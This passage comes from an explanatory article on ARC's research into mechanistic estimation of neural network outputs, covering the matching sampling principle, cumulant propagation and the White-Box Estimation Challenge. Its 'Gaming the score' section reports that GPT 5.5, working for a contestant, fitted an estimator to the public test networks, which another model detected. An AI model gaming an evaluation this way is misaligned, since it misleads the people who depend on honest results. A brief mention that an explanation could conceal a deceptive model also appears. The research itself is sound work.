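| (4, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the regression returns −1.5 for a matrix without negative entries. The permanent of such a matrix cannot be negative, since every product in the sum is at least 0. This proof takes one line, and an estimator that respects proofs should be able to use it.

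The obvious fix is to replace negative estimates for such matrices with 0, which brings every estimate it changes closer to the truth. But the original regression's errors averaged zero, and the fix raises some estimates without lowering any. The new estimates are therefore too high on average, so the estimator is no longer 1-accurate.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that an estimator could perhaps restore the balance artificially by returning the same constant for all matrices without negative entries and using an adjusted regression for the rest. They reject this because the estimator would ignore the row, column and matrix estimates in exactly the cases where the proof applies.

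The product formula is never negative on these matrices, but it fails the accuracy conditions. Over the sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of zeros and ones, all equally likely, the permanent averages 0.5 and the formula averages 0.41, so the formula is not 1-accurate. (The formula is set to 0 for the matrix of zeros, where it would otherwise divide by zero.) The row estimate is both 1-accurate and self-accurate on these matrices. Its errors therefore average to zero, but its mean squared error is 0.063, compared with 0.034 for the product formula.

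### Why ARC dropped accuracy

Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality. Accuracy can be intractable in a simple setting, as with the normal variables, and it can exclude a reasonable way of combining arguments, as with the permanent. It is a condition on what one could add to an estimate, so it fits poorly with corrections that multiply.

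They thought the greatest limitation was perhaps the choice of D, which they called "seemingly arbitrary". They wanted G to turn a state of knowledge into an estimate, with a background distribution as at most a temporary aid. Their goal was a "distribution-free" perspective.

It is not obvious that one exists. Even the guess of 4.5 for an unknown digit treats the ten digits as equally likely. A defender of the goal could reply that this only requires having no reason to favor any digit, not a population of similar sums. But that reply relies on the presumption of independence and related defaults, and the search for a formal standard began with those defaults.

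They still believe in the principle of unpredictable errors but have no formal version that satisfies them. They hope to find a property that, together with linearity and respect for proofs, would force an estimator to behave reasonably. Those two properties alone are too weak. Eric Neyman's 2024 dissertation gives an algorithm that has both for boolean circuits, but arguments that contain no useful information can change its estimates.

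Even a good method of combining arguments would not solve the problem of selective arguments. In the digit-sum example, the sixth digits of √101 and √104 are 5 and 9. Someone who presents only these two correct calculations raises the estimate from 90 to 95, although the true sum is 78. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the estimator should detect the selection or whether a separate measure of an argument's quality should penalize it.

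By the time the paper appeared, ARC had mostly turned to activation modeling, which tries to represent the statistical properties of the values inside a network.

### How much the choice of problems matters

The three-bit circuit shows why the choice of D matters. Its two AND gates share an input, and its true average is 16/64. If the gates' inputs were all separate coin flips, the average would be 30/64. Suppose an estimator cannot distinguish between these two kinds of circuit. If half of the circuits in D have a shared input, the only constant estimate with an average error of zero is 23/64, which is wrong for every circuit. If nine in ten do, that estimate becomes 17.4/64, even though each circuit's true average is the same as before.

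If an argument shows the estimator whether the gates share an input, the estimator can return whichever of 16/64 and 30/64 is correct, however common sharing is. D matters only for what the arguments leave undetermined. In practice that will usually be a lot, since nobody needs a heuristic estimate of something already worked out completely.

The permanent shows the same dependence with more arguments. If the entries are fair coin flips instead of normal numbers, the regression for 2 × 2 matrices becomes

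(5 + 26 · row estimate + 26 · column estimate − 36 · matrix estimate) / 17

For the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose permanent is 1, the first regression gives exactly 1 and this one gives 0.76. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), whose permanent is 0, the first gives 0.5 and this one gives exactly 0. Each is the best linear combination for its own population, and we cannot tell from the permanents which population to use.

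Some of the difficulties come from requiring accuracy, not from using true values. Accuracy requires errors to be exactly uncorrelated with the predictors. This requirement made the weights for normal variables hard to compute and ruled out the repaired regression. Someone who scored estimators by mean squared error could accept an imperfect combination and would prefer the repaired regression.

However, mean squared error depends on D. The product formula had a lower error than the row estimate on matrices of zeros and ones. If the entries are standard normal, the row estimate has a mean squared error of 1, while the product formula's is infinite because it divides by the square of the entries' sum, which can be almost zero.

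An estimator's score on a single expression does not show whether it uses its arguments well. An estimator that returned 78 for the sum of digits before any calculation would score perfectly and beat the reasonable guess of 90, but it might merely have stored the answer. The estimator has to be tested on many problems, and someone has to choose them.

The true value of each expression does not depend on D. The permanent of the matrix with a single 4 is 0, so an estimate of −1.5 is wrong for any D. If one estimator is at least as close as another on every expression, as the repaired regression is, its mean squared error is no larger for any choice of D. The choice of D affects the ranking only when each estimator is closer on some expressions.

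The choice of distribution is also less arbitrary when someone has a particular use in mind. An engineer who needs the permanents of matrices of zeros and ones has no reason to care about matrices with normally distributed entries. ARC later made a choice of this kind, scoring estimators on networks with random weights. If people state the distribution in advance, they can still disagree about whether it was the right one, but they don't need intuition to find out which estimator has the smaller average error.

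## Using random sampling as the standard to match

Comparing average errors shows which of two estimators is better, but not whether either is good enough. Suppose a function returns 0 and 1 about equally often, and an estimator of its average has a mean squared error of 0.01. Averaging 25 random runs would do equally well, since a single run has a variance of 0.25 and 0.25/25 = 0.01. The estimator is excellent if it takes no longer than a single run, but poor if it takes as long as ten thousand, because sampling would reach an error of 0.000025 in that time. The true value alone is therefore not enough to judge whether an estimate is good, since an estimate can be far from the truth and still be the best available in the time it takes.

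ARC says that before 2025 it had "no particular benchmark by which to judge" its progress or decide whether its methods were good enough. It then chose random sampling as the benchmark. Sampling works for any function whose outputs have a finite variance, and the compute it needs and its expected error are easy to state. ARC has stated several versions of the matching sampling principle, its conjecture that reasoning can always do at least as well as sampling.

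### The first version

Let M be an architecture, meaning the layout of a network, and let θ be its parameters. The function M_θ takes a string x of random bits and returns a number. In ARC's first attempt, the principle is:

- For every architecture M, there is an estimator G_M such that
- for all parameters θ, there is an explanation π with |π| ≤ O(|θ|) such that
- for every tolerance ε > 0, three conditions hold:
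  1. G_M(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
  2. (G_M(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)].
  3. G_M is mechanistic.

The first two conditions come from Monte Carlo sampling with 1/ε² runs, which takes Time(M_θ)/ε² and has an expected squared error of ε² · Var[M_θ(x)]. With ε = 0.1, the estimator gets roughly the time of a hundred runs. If the output is 0 or 1 equally often, the estimator's squared error may be at most 0.0025. The O in the time limit allows any constant factor, so an estimator that always took a thousand times as long as sampling would still meet the limit, even if it was too slow to be useful.

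ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, it means that the estimator has to deduce its answer from the structure of M_θ, without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Without this condition, the principle would be nearly trivial, because sampling meets the other two conditions on average without using an explanation.

Because G_M comes before θ in the statement, a single algorithm has to work for every network with the same architecture, and it can't have facts about one particular network built into it. Those facts belong in π, which may depend on θ but not on ε, so the same explanation has to support both quick, rough estimates and slow, precise ones.

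ARC limits the length of π because it wants to learn explanations alongside networks, and this would be too slow if the explanations were much larger than the networks. It also argues that an object with far more structure than its size would be an "outrageous coincidence".

### Answers hidden in the explanation

For the three-bit circuit, π could contain only the number 1/4, which G_M would then return. This is short, fast and exactly right, and the same trick works for any network. Condition 3 should exclude it, but can't do so reliably because the condition is undefined. ARC concedes that for this reason its first version "doesn't quite make sense".

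Its repair relies on the idea that someone who understands a network's structure can answer many questions about it. ARC splits the input into a *context* c and a remainder x, both made of random bits, and asks for the average output in a randomly chosen context. The estimator now receives c as well, and condition 2 becomes

E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

The rest of the statement stays the same. This is the version that ARC endorses.

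In a chess program, for example, c could encode a position and x the random choices the players make from there. According to *Returning to ARC*, an explanation of the program should make it possible to predict how often it wins from a given position, with less computation than playing out many games.

The repair works only when there are many more contexts than the explanation π can store answers for. If c has 30 bits, there are about a billion contexts, and an explanation the size of a million-parameter network can't store a separate answer for each. If c has only 10 bits, it can easily store all 1,024 answers.

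A single stored number can still be as accurate as many samples. Suppose the output is always 0 or 1 and its average varies only slightly between contexts, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.01. An explanation that stores only the number 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.0001, which sampling needs about 2,500 runs per context to match. With a larger budget, sampling is more accurate. Since π has to work for every ε, the stored number eventually fails unless the average is the same in essentially every context.

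ARC does not require a good estimate in every context. A context could be the code of an arbitrary program, which M_θ then runs on x. Since π cannot depend on c, the estimator would have to handle the worst possible program without any advice, and ARC considers this too much to ask. But an average over contexts can hide serious mistakes. For example, a detector might return 0 or 1 equally often in nearly all contexts, but always return 1 in one context in ten thousand. An estimate of 1/2 everywhere then has a mean squared error of 0.000025, about the same as averaging ten thousand random runs per context. If a 1 means a catastrophe, the exceptional contexts may be the ones people most need to find.

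Averaging over contexts also brings back a distribution over instances, which ARC had hoped to avoid in 2024. The contexts are uniformly random bits, but M can begin by turning those bits into prompts, chess positions or anything else. The principle therefore covers many distributions, though anyone who tests it on real networks still has to choose one.

ARC also considers architectures that can run any program, with θ as the program and a limit on the number of steps. Solving this case would solve all the others, because one can rewrite any network as a program only a constant amount longer. In a variant without explanations, the program is the random context. Every program then has some positive probability, so the average error can shrink to zero only if the error shrinks to zero for each program. The estimator would have to discover the structure of every program by itself, given enough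 time. ARC calls this claim "arguably bold".

The tolerance ε is not essential. Let M′ be a function that runs M on m random inputs and returns the average. M′ takes m times as long as M and has 1/m of the variance, so matching one run of M′ is the same as matching m runs of M. ARC can state nearly the same principle with ε fixed at 1, if a single estimator works for every m.

### A function with 1,024 random cases

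To explain why it aims only to match sampling, ARC describes a circuit that takes 100 input bits and returns 0 or 1. Only the first ten bits affect the output, so there are 1,024 distinct cases. The outputs look random, and 49% of them happen to be 1. An explanation can include the fact that only ten bits matter. The 49% has no structural reason, so the explanation should leave it out, and the estimator has to find it by running the circuit.

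Suppose there is time for 512 runs. The estimator can check 512 distinct cases and count each of the others as 1/2. Each unchecked case adds a variance of 1/4 to the error in the total, so over many functions of this kind the expected squared error of the average is

(512 × 1/4) / 1,024² ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴

Someone who draws 512 random inputs will check some cases repeatedly and miss others. The expected squared error is then

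(1/4) / 512 ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴

which is four times as large. Avoiding repeats accounts for half of this factor, since the plain average of 512 distinct cases has an expected squared error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Using 1/2 for the unchecked cases halves it again.

| Runs | Expected squared error, random draws | Expected squared error, distinct cases and 1/2 for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻² | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
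| 256 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 512 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |

For k runs, the ratio of the two errors is k(1,024 − k)/1,024², which is largest at k = 512, so ARC's choice of 512 is the budget at which sampling compares best. Guessing 1/2 with no runs already has an expected squared error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which sampling needs 1,024 draws to match.

All of this assumes that 1/2 is the right guess for an unchecked case. If 90% of the cases return 1 and π contains no information about the bias, the estimator finds 90% among the cases it checks, counts the rest as 1/2, and returns about 0.7. Its squared error is 0.04, more than 200 times that of sampling. ARC would respond that 1,024 fair coin flips practically never give 90% heads, so the bias must have a reason, and a complete explanation would include that reason.

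### Explaining a network during training

An explanation that merely exists is no help to anyone who cannot find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters T(s). The seed determines the starting weights and the random choices of training data. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed and produces the explanation E(s). For every architecture there has to be an estimator such that, for every T, there is an E with Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)) and

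E_{c,s}[(G_M(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]]

for every ε. The estimator has the same time limit as before and still has to be mechanistic.

Because E has the seed, it can follow the training step by step and extend the explanation as the network acquires structure. If E takes as long as T, it doubles the computation needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. The main version of the principle is the special case where both algorithms have unlimited time, so T can select the worst parameters and E can select the most helpful explanation.

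Winer of ARC draws on cryptography to argue for following a network through training instead of studying only the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient observer can learn nothing from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, nobody could extract an explanation from them, but someone who had watched the structure form during training might still have one.

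Neither version requires G_M to check whether π is true. In the train-and-explain version, the bound on the average error guarantees accuracy whether or not the estimator can verify what E produces. ARC also points out that some useful facts have no short proof. Suppose T tries about a million functions, each with 1,024 random cases, and keeps the one whose average is furthest from 1/2. That average will be around 0.42 or 0.58, roughly five standard deviations from 1/2, though there is no structural reason for it. An estimator that checks 512 cases and counts the rest as 1/2 now has an expected squared error of about 0.0015, three times that of sampling. E followed the search and can record in π that the function is an extreme one, but it has no short proof of this. ARC thinks G_M should accept the record without proof.

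ARC admits that this fits awkwardly with its view that explanations describe structure and not chance. Its refined rule is that π should omit accidents but include any odd fact that training produced. In practice, a note that the average is near 0.58 differs from an answer improperly written into π only in its origin. However, averaging over many contexts limits how much anyone can gain from such notes.

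A version with verifiable advice would have to give the estimator more time, and ARC suggests |θ| times as much. If every setting of θ gives an unrelated random function, picking the most extreme of the 2^|θ| functions multiplies the squared deviation from 1/2 by roughly |θ|, and the extra time makes up for this. ARC does not expect this to be practical. For a network with a million parameters, it would take at least a million times as much computation as sampling.

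Requiring a full proof would make the principle much less plausible. A logical formula that no assignment satisfies returns 0 on every input, so its variance is 0 and the estimate must be exactly 0. If π had to be a proof of this, every unsatisfiable formula would need a short, quickly checkable proof. Most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

### Reasons to believe the principle

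Sampling can outperform the mechanistic estimate only if the estimate misses something. Suppose simple reasoning about a circuit gives an average of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a gap too large to be chance. Ten thousand random runs are enough to detect it. ARC argues that the gap must have a cause, such as two gates that share an input, and that the explanation π could have included this cause. Once π covers all the structure, the remaining details should behave like the 1,024 coin flips, where checking distinct cases is at least as good as sampling.

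The weak point is the assumption that every such gap has a cause that fits in a short explanation. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues for this from the history of mathematics and physics, where people have eventually understood nearly every surprising result of a computation well enough to predict it approximately. But those were problems that people found interesting and could work on by hand, so they are weaker evidence about networks with a trillion parameters. Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but thinks there is a less than even chance that finding them for neural networks is tractable. The main version of the principle depends on such explanations always existing, and "train and explain" also needs something like a tractable way to find them.

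Some special cases support the principle. The first that ARC studied is estimating the probability that a random vector has a nonnegative dot product with each of k given random vectors. For two vectors, the presumption of independence suggests 1/4, which is correct if they are at right angles, but the answer is 1/3 if they are 60 degrees apart. ARC's algorithm takes the k conditions one at a time. After each, it replaces the function that tests all the conditions so far with its best low-degree polynomial approximation, and at the end it computes the exact average of the last polynomial. On average over random choices of the k vectors, the algorithm competes with sampling.

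ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to random 3-SAT formulas and the permanents of random matrices. The new standard allows any way of combining estimates of a permanent if the result is mechanistic, fast and accurate enough, unlike the 2024 accuracy conditions. Wu and colleagues have since proved that mechanistic estimates match sampling for certain very wide networks with random weights.

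These results do not quite cover "every ε", because the algorithm for random vectors becomes too slow when 1/ε exceeds 2^√n, where n is the number of dimensions. ARC cares mainly about much larger tolerances, though. More importantly, random problems have so little structure that the estimators need no explanation, so these results do not test the principle's boldest claim, that a short explanation always suffices. Winer of ARC writes that ARC does not yet fully understand how to turn structure into advice for any nontrivial problem, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

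### Objections and replies

ARC hopes an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. ARC illustrates this with a catastrophe detector that returns 1 only if three independent conditions all hold. Each condition has a probability of one in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Sampling would take around 10^18 runs to find a catastrophe, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately with about three million runs in total.

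In this example, however, the three separate probabilities still come from sampling. The estimate improves because we know the conditions are independent, which suggests that what matters is using structure, whether or not we also sample. ARC would reply that each condition may have further structure, which sampling would again miss. ARC doesn't object to randomness itself. Winer allows a mechanistic estimator to choose at random which cases to check, as long as it infers nothing from them about the others.

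Plain Monte Carlo, ARC's benchmark, is also a rather low standard, because an estimator can beat it and still do worse than another known sampling method. *Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event of interest is more common, and weights each result to correct for the change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reported that importance sampling outperformed ARC's own methods at estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in small language models, even though ARC's methods beat plain sampling.

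ARC replies that the principle also covers better sampling methods. Let Est be a method that uses random bits r and gives the correct average of M_θ in expectation. Est is itself a computation with random inputs, so we can define a new function M′(r) = Est(M_θ, r). The average of M′ equals the average of M_θ, and the variance of M′ is the expected squared error of Est. Applied to M′ with ε = 1, the principle implies that there is a mechanistic estimate that is at least as accurate as Est and takes about as long. One gap in this argument is that the principle allows a different estimator for every architecture, and therefore for every sampling method. The argument also assumes the principle, so it gives no reason to think that existing mechanistic estimators can beat importance sampling.

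ARC refers readers to three posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, for objections to its plans. One obstacle they describe is that some facts have no deeper reason. A language model gives "Obama" a high probability after "Barack" because the two words often occur together in its training data, and an explanation has to include this as a bare fact. But if any fact could be included this way, so could "the model behaves well when asked to", which would explain nothing and might conceal a deceptive model. Someone would have to draw a line between these cases, and also decide which of a model's countless behaviors to include in an explanation of limited length.

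ARC's reply has become bolder since Matolcsi left. It now separates facts about the data from facts about the computation. A finished network with a specified input distribution is purely a computation, and ARC expects to explain all of its learned structure. The explanation covers the whole network, so nobody has to decide which behaviors to explain. The estimator handles unstructured details by running longer, as with the 1,024 cases. When the input distribution is unknown, ARC wants to assume only simple facts about it. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters to express, whereas the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model.

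This answers much of the objection in principle, but it makes the goal harder to reach, because ARC can no longer dismiss an unexplained regularity in a network as a brute fact. According to the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

Measurement can settle disputes about some parts of the standard. Given an estimator, a family of networks and a value of ε, anyone can time the estimator and compare its mean squared error with that of sampling. Claims about every architecture and every ε require a proof, since no finite set of tests can cover them. Neither measurement nor proof determines whether an estimator is mechanistic. Suppose an estimator multiplies its result by a correction factor fitted to the sampled outputs of a thousand other networks. Two researchers could agree on its speed and error yet disagree about whether it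 assumes that new cases resemble old ones.

The published summary of Hilton's talk suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings. That definition would be circular as long as the principle itself requires the estimator to be mechanistic. ARC says that its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their work. They rely on their own judgment, much as the logicians of the 1980s did to recognize wrong conclusions. The difference is that an estimator that satisfies ARC's researchers can still fail on speed or error.

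## Tests on randomly initialized networks

A neural network's weights are random numbers before training starts. ARC chose networks in this state for its first full comparison between mechanistic estimates and sampling because they are the simplest networks and every trained network starts as one. ARC likens them to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which it expects to be much harder, would be a way to update an explanation after each training step.

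In May 2026, Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons. In each hidden layer, the network multiplies a vector of n numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function, normally ReLU, to every entry. After L hidden layers, it multiplies by one more matrix. Every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The estimator receives all the weights of one network and must return the average of each of the network's n outputs over these random inputs.

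The exact formula for one hidden layer doesn't work for two, because the neurons in the second layer receive inputs that are correlated with each other and not quite normally distributed. The estimator has to account for both without running the network.

### Cumulants

Each neuron in a wide network adds up many small terms, and such sums are nearly normal. *Cumulants* measure how far a distribution is from normal. For a variable X with mean μ, the first four are:

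- the mean, μ
- the variance, E[(X − μ)²]
- E[(X − μ)³], which measures asymmetry
- E[(X − μ)⁴] − 3 · variance², which measures how heavy the tails are

For a normal variable, every cumulant from the third onward is 0. A fair coin that gives +1 or −1 has variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 1 − 3 = −2. Cumulants of independent variables add, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its kth cumulant by c^k. The sum of n such coins, divided by √n, therefore has variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of −2/n, which is about −0.008 for 256 coins.

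Joint cumulants describe the links between variables. For two variables,

E[XY] = κ[X] · κ[Y] + κ[X, Y]

where κ[X] is the mean of X and κ[X, Y] is the covariance. Setting the covariance to 0 gives the presumption of independence. For three variables there is one term for each way of dividing them into groups:

E[XYZ] = κ[X]κ[Y]κ[Z] + κ[X]κ[Y, Z] + κ[Y]κ[X, Z] + κ[Z]κ[X, Y] + κ[X, Y, Z]

*Cumulant propagation*, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022, propagates cumulants up to order K through a computation and assumes that higher-order cumulants are zero. A larger K accounts for more dependencies between variables but requires more computation.

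Cumulants are easy to propagate through a matrix multiplication but hard to propagate through a ReLU. If a layer's inputs have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, multiplying by a weight matrix W gives mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ, and higher cumulants follow a similar rule.

### Hermite expansions

Wu and colleagues handle ReLU by writing it as a series of *Hermite polynomials*, which begin 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. If Z is standard normal, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials of Z averages 0. One can therefore find the coefficient of each polynomial separately, by averaging its product with ReLU(Z) and dividing by k!, where k is the degree. The series starts

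ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

The constant term is the average output of the ReLU. For a neuron whose input has a different mean and variance, one shifts and rescales the polynomials to match.

The series also shows how ReLU changes a covariance. If two neurons receive standard normal inputs with correlation ρ, the covariance of their outputs is

0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …

In a wide random network, the correlation ρ between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n. For n = 256 that is about 0.06, and the first term alone gives 98% of the covariance. But for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, ρ = 1 and the first term gives 0.25 instead of the true 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore compute the variances exactly and use the short formula only for pairs of different neurons.

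### Mean and covariance propagation

With K = 1, or *mean propagation*, the estimator keeps the mean of every neuron and a single number s, the average variance across the layer. It starts with means of 0 and s = 1, and repeats these steps in each hidden layer:

1. Multiply the vector of means by the weight matrix.
2. Estimate the variance of each neuron's input as s times the sum of the neuron's squared weights. This treats the previous layer's outputs as uncorrelated.
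3. Treat each neuron's input as normal, with that mean and variance, and compute the exact average of its ReLU output and of the output's square.
4. Use these to update the means and s.

After the final matrix multiplication, the vector of means is the estimate.

When K = 2, the method is called *covariance propagation*, and a full covariance matrix Σ replaces s. The estimator updates Σ to WΣWᵀ at each multiplication by a weight matrix W. At each ReLU, it computes the variances exactly and multiplies the covariance of neurons i and j by cᵢcⱼ, where cᵢ is the probability that neuron i's input is positive.

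In a small network with a standard normal input x, two ReLU neurons receive x and −x, and a ReLU neuron in the next layer receives the first one's output minus the second's. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the last neuron returns ReLU(x), which averages 0.399.

Mean propagation computes a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341 for each of the first two neurons. It treats them as uncorrelated, so their difference gets mean 0 and variance 0.682. The ReLU formula then gives 0.399 × √0.682 = 0.329, which is 0.070 too low.

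The inputs x and −x have covariance −1, and each is positive half the time, so covariance propagation estimates the covariance of the two outputs as −1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = −0.25. This raises the variance of the difference to 0.682 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.182 and the estimate to 0.399 × √1.182 = 0.434, which halves the error to 0.035. The remaining error comes from the short covariance formula, since the true covariance is −0.159. A correlation of −1 is about the worst case for that formula and rarely occurs in wide random networks.

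With K = 3, the estimator also tracks a cumulant for every triple of neurons. For odd K, it tracks one more number that summarizes the cumulants of order K + 1, as s does in mean propagation.

### What Wu and colleagues proved

Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/n^K and takes time of order n^(K+1). Sampling needs about n^K runs to reach the same error, and each run takes about n² operations, for a total of about n^(K+2). Cumulant propagation therefore seems to be faster by a factor of n. But K has to be a whole number, so if the desired error falls between two orders, the estimator has to use the higher one and may lose the whole advantage.

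Both main theorems concern networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions, and independent normal weights. As the width n grows, the tolerance ε may shrink, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The mean squared error is an average over random weights.

- Theorem 5.1: there is an estimator with mean squared error O(ε²) that runs in time O(n²/ε²), the same as sampling.
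- Theorem 5.2: if ε² is also O(1/n²), the estimator can run in time O(n/ε²), which is n times faster.

The faster version stores the cumulants of order three and above in a factorized form, which saves a factor of n without changing the estimate.

The theorems cover only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend both proofs to general ones. The theorems leave the constant factors open, so they do not show how wide a network has to be before the estimator outperforms sampling. Nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and ε goes to 0. The matching sampling principle is therefore only partly proved, even for random networks.

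### Results at realistic widths

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, using K from 1 to 4 and five random seeds for each configuration. To get reference values, they ran each network on 2^34 random inputs, about 17 billion. They divided every squared error by the variance of a single run, so that sampling with N runs scores exactly 1/N. On this scale, noise in the reference values adds only about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

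With width 256 and 4 hidden layers, the best versions of cumulant propagation beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. At some budgets, they needed less than a hundredth of the operations for the same error. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was around a factor of 1,000. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a form of sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly, improved on plain sampling by at most a factor of about 10.

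The estimator's main weakness is depth. With 8 hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows like (L/n)^K, which roughly matches their measurements. If so, doubling the depth at K = 3 would multiply the error by eight, whereas sampling's error does not grow with depth. In narrow networks, raising K could make the estimate worse.

The comparison also depends on whether one counts operations or measures running time. Wu and colleagues found the hundredfold advantage by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions, multiplications and the like. They left out repeated calculations, which their program makes because it ignores the symmetry of the cumulants. Measured in seconds on a graphics processor, cumulant propagation still came out ahead with 2 hidden layers but generally did much less well. They attribute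 this mostly to inefficient Python code and expect better programming to fix it.

They also used the estimates to train a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" of width 16, by reducing the estimated difference between the two networks' outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. One possible reason is that the student stops being a random network as it learns. Another is that the error in a sampled estimate changes direction from step to step and can cancel out over time, while a mechanistic estimate's error may stay the same.

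### Two details that turned out to be essential

Wu and colleagues tested the estimator without computing the variances exactly or adding the extra number for odd K. Its mean squared error then stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and it could no longer compete with sampling.

This is because the first term of the covariance formula, if used for variances too, would give 0.25 instead of 0.341 for each neuron whose input is centered on 0, which is about a quarter too low. The next layer adds up n such variances, so its own variance would be too low by a similar proportion however large n is. With K = 1, the stripped-down version sets the variance of every neuron's input to 1, although the true value in the first layer is about 2.

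The stripped-down method is still cumulant propagation and still relies on the argument that wide layers are nearly normal, so someone judging by plausibility would have had little reason to reject it. ARC says it discovered these details only because its research goal was to outperform sampling. It found them by analyzing the error mathematically, not by trial and error on networks. That analysis requires a true value to measure the error from.

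### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, invited the public to find better methods. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average outputs. ARC encouraged contestants to use language models because it also wanted to find out how much progress the models could make on a research problem with a clear metric.

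A program's score on each network is

mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B)

where C is the number of operations it used and B is the budget. Lower scores are better. A program that exceeds the budget gets the score for an estimate of all zeros. The first version of the rules had 0.5 in place of 0.1. Under this formula a plain sampler has nothing to gain from using more of the budget: twice as many samples halve the expected error but double C. Only the last layer counts, because, as AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) explains, scoring every layer would combine many separate problems into one.

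| Round | Width × layers | Budget per network (FLOPs) | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 × 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | none |
| Phase 1 | 256 × 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 × 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

One run of a network takes about 2n² operations per layer, so the compute budget in every round allows about 65,000 runs. In each phase, four-fifths of the prize money goes to the three best scores ($50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 in Phase 2). The rest goes to the algorithmic idea that ARC considers most valuable.

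The true averages have no known formula, so the organizers estimate them by sampling. By default, AIcrowd's software runs each network on a billion inputs, which takes about four hours for 100 networks on one graphics processor. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) puts this computation at about 15,000 times what a contestant may use.

Two contestants compared the first layer's reference values with the exact ReLU formula, and both inferred a sample size of about a billion. One estimated the remaining noise in the last layer at 6.1 × 10⁻¹¹ and the other at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published methods. Another contestant measured the variance of a single run at about 0.04, which implies noise of 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for a sample of that size. These differences hardly matter for the ranking, because the entry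 that led the public standings when Phase 1 closed had a squared error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, at least 180 times any of these estimates.

### Gaming the score

ARC warned at the start that its operation counter was "definitely hackable", for example by changing the counts held in memory, and made contestants responsible for not hacking it. Some of the later problems were honest mistakes. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an update of the earlier survey, reports that the contestant mliston found an operation whose multiplications were counted but whose additions were not. This allowed about twice as many samples for the same operation count. mliston disclosed the bug and did not select the affected entry, which ranked 11th in the survey.

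Other entries were harder to explain. marius_binner, in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, pointed to one that used the same amount of compute on every private test network but varying amounts on the 50 public ones, which suggests that it treated the public networks specially. Two entries at the top of the Phase 1 standings had scores of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, better than any published method could account for. A final rescoring removed both, without a public explanation of how they had worked. jamesrahenry also describes how GPT 5.5, working for a contestant, fitted an estimator to the public test networks, and a second language model detected this.

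The organizers' main defense is to rerun each team's chosen entry on new networks, which nobody could have memorized. For Phase 2, they also banned substantial calculation outside the counting software.

The accuracy half of the score is a fact about the network, but the compute half also depends on the organizers' decisions, even when operations are counted honestly. Partway through Phase 1, the organizers began counting 64-bit arithmetic as twice as much compute as 32-bit arithmetic. The score of an entry described in *Phase 1 write-up* went from 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.77 × 10⁻⁶, although the program and the accuracy of its estimates had not changed.

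### Phase 1: sampling in front

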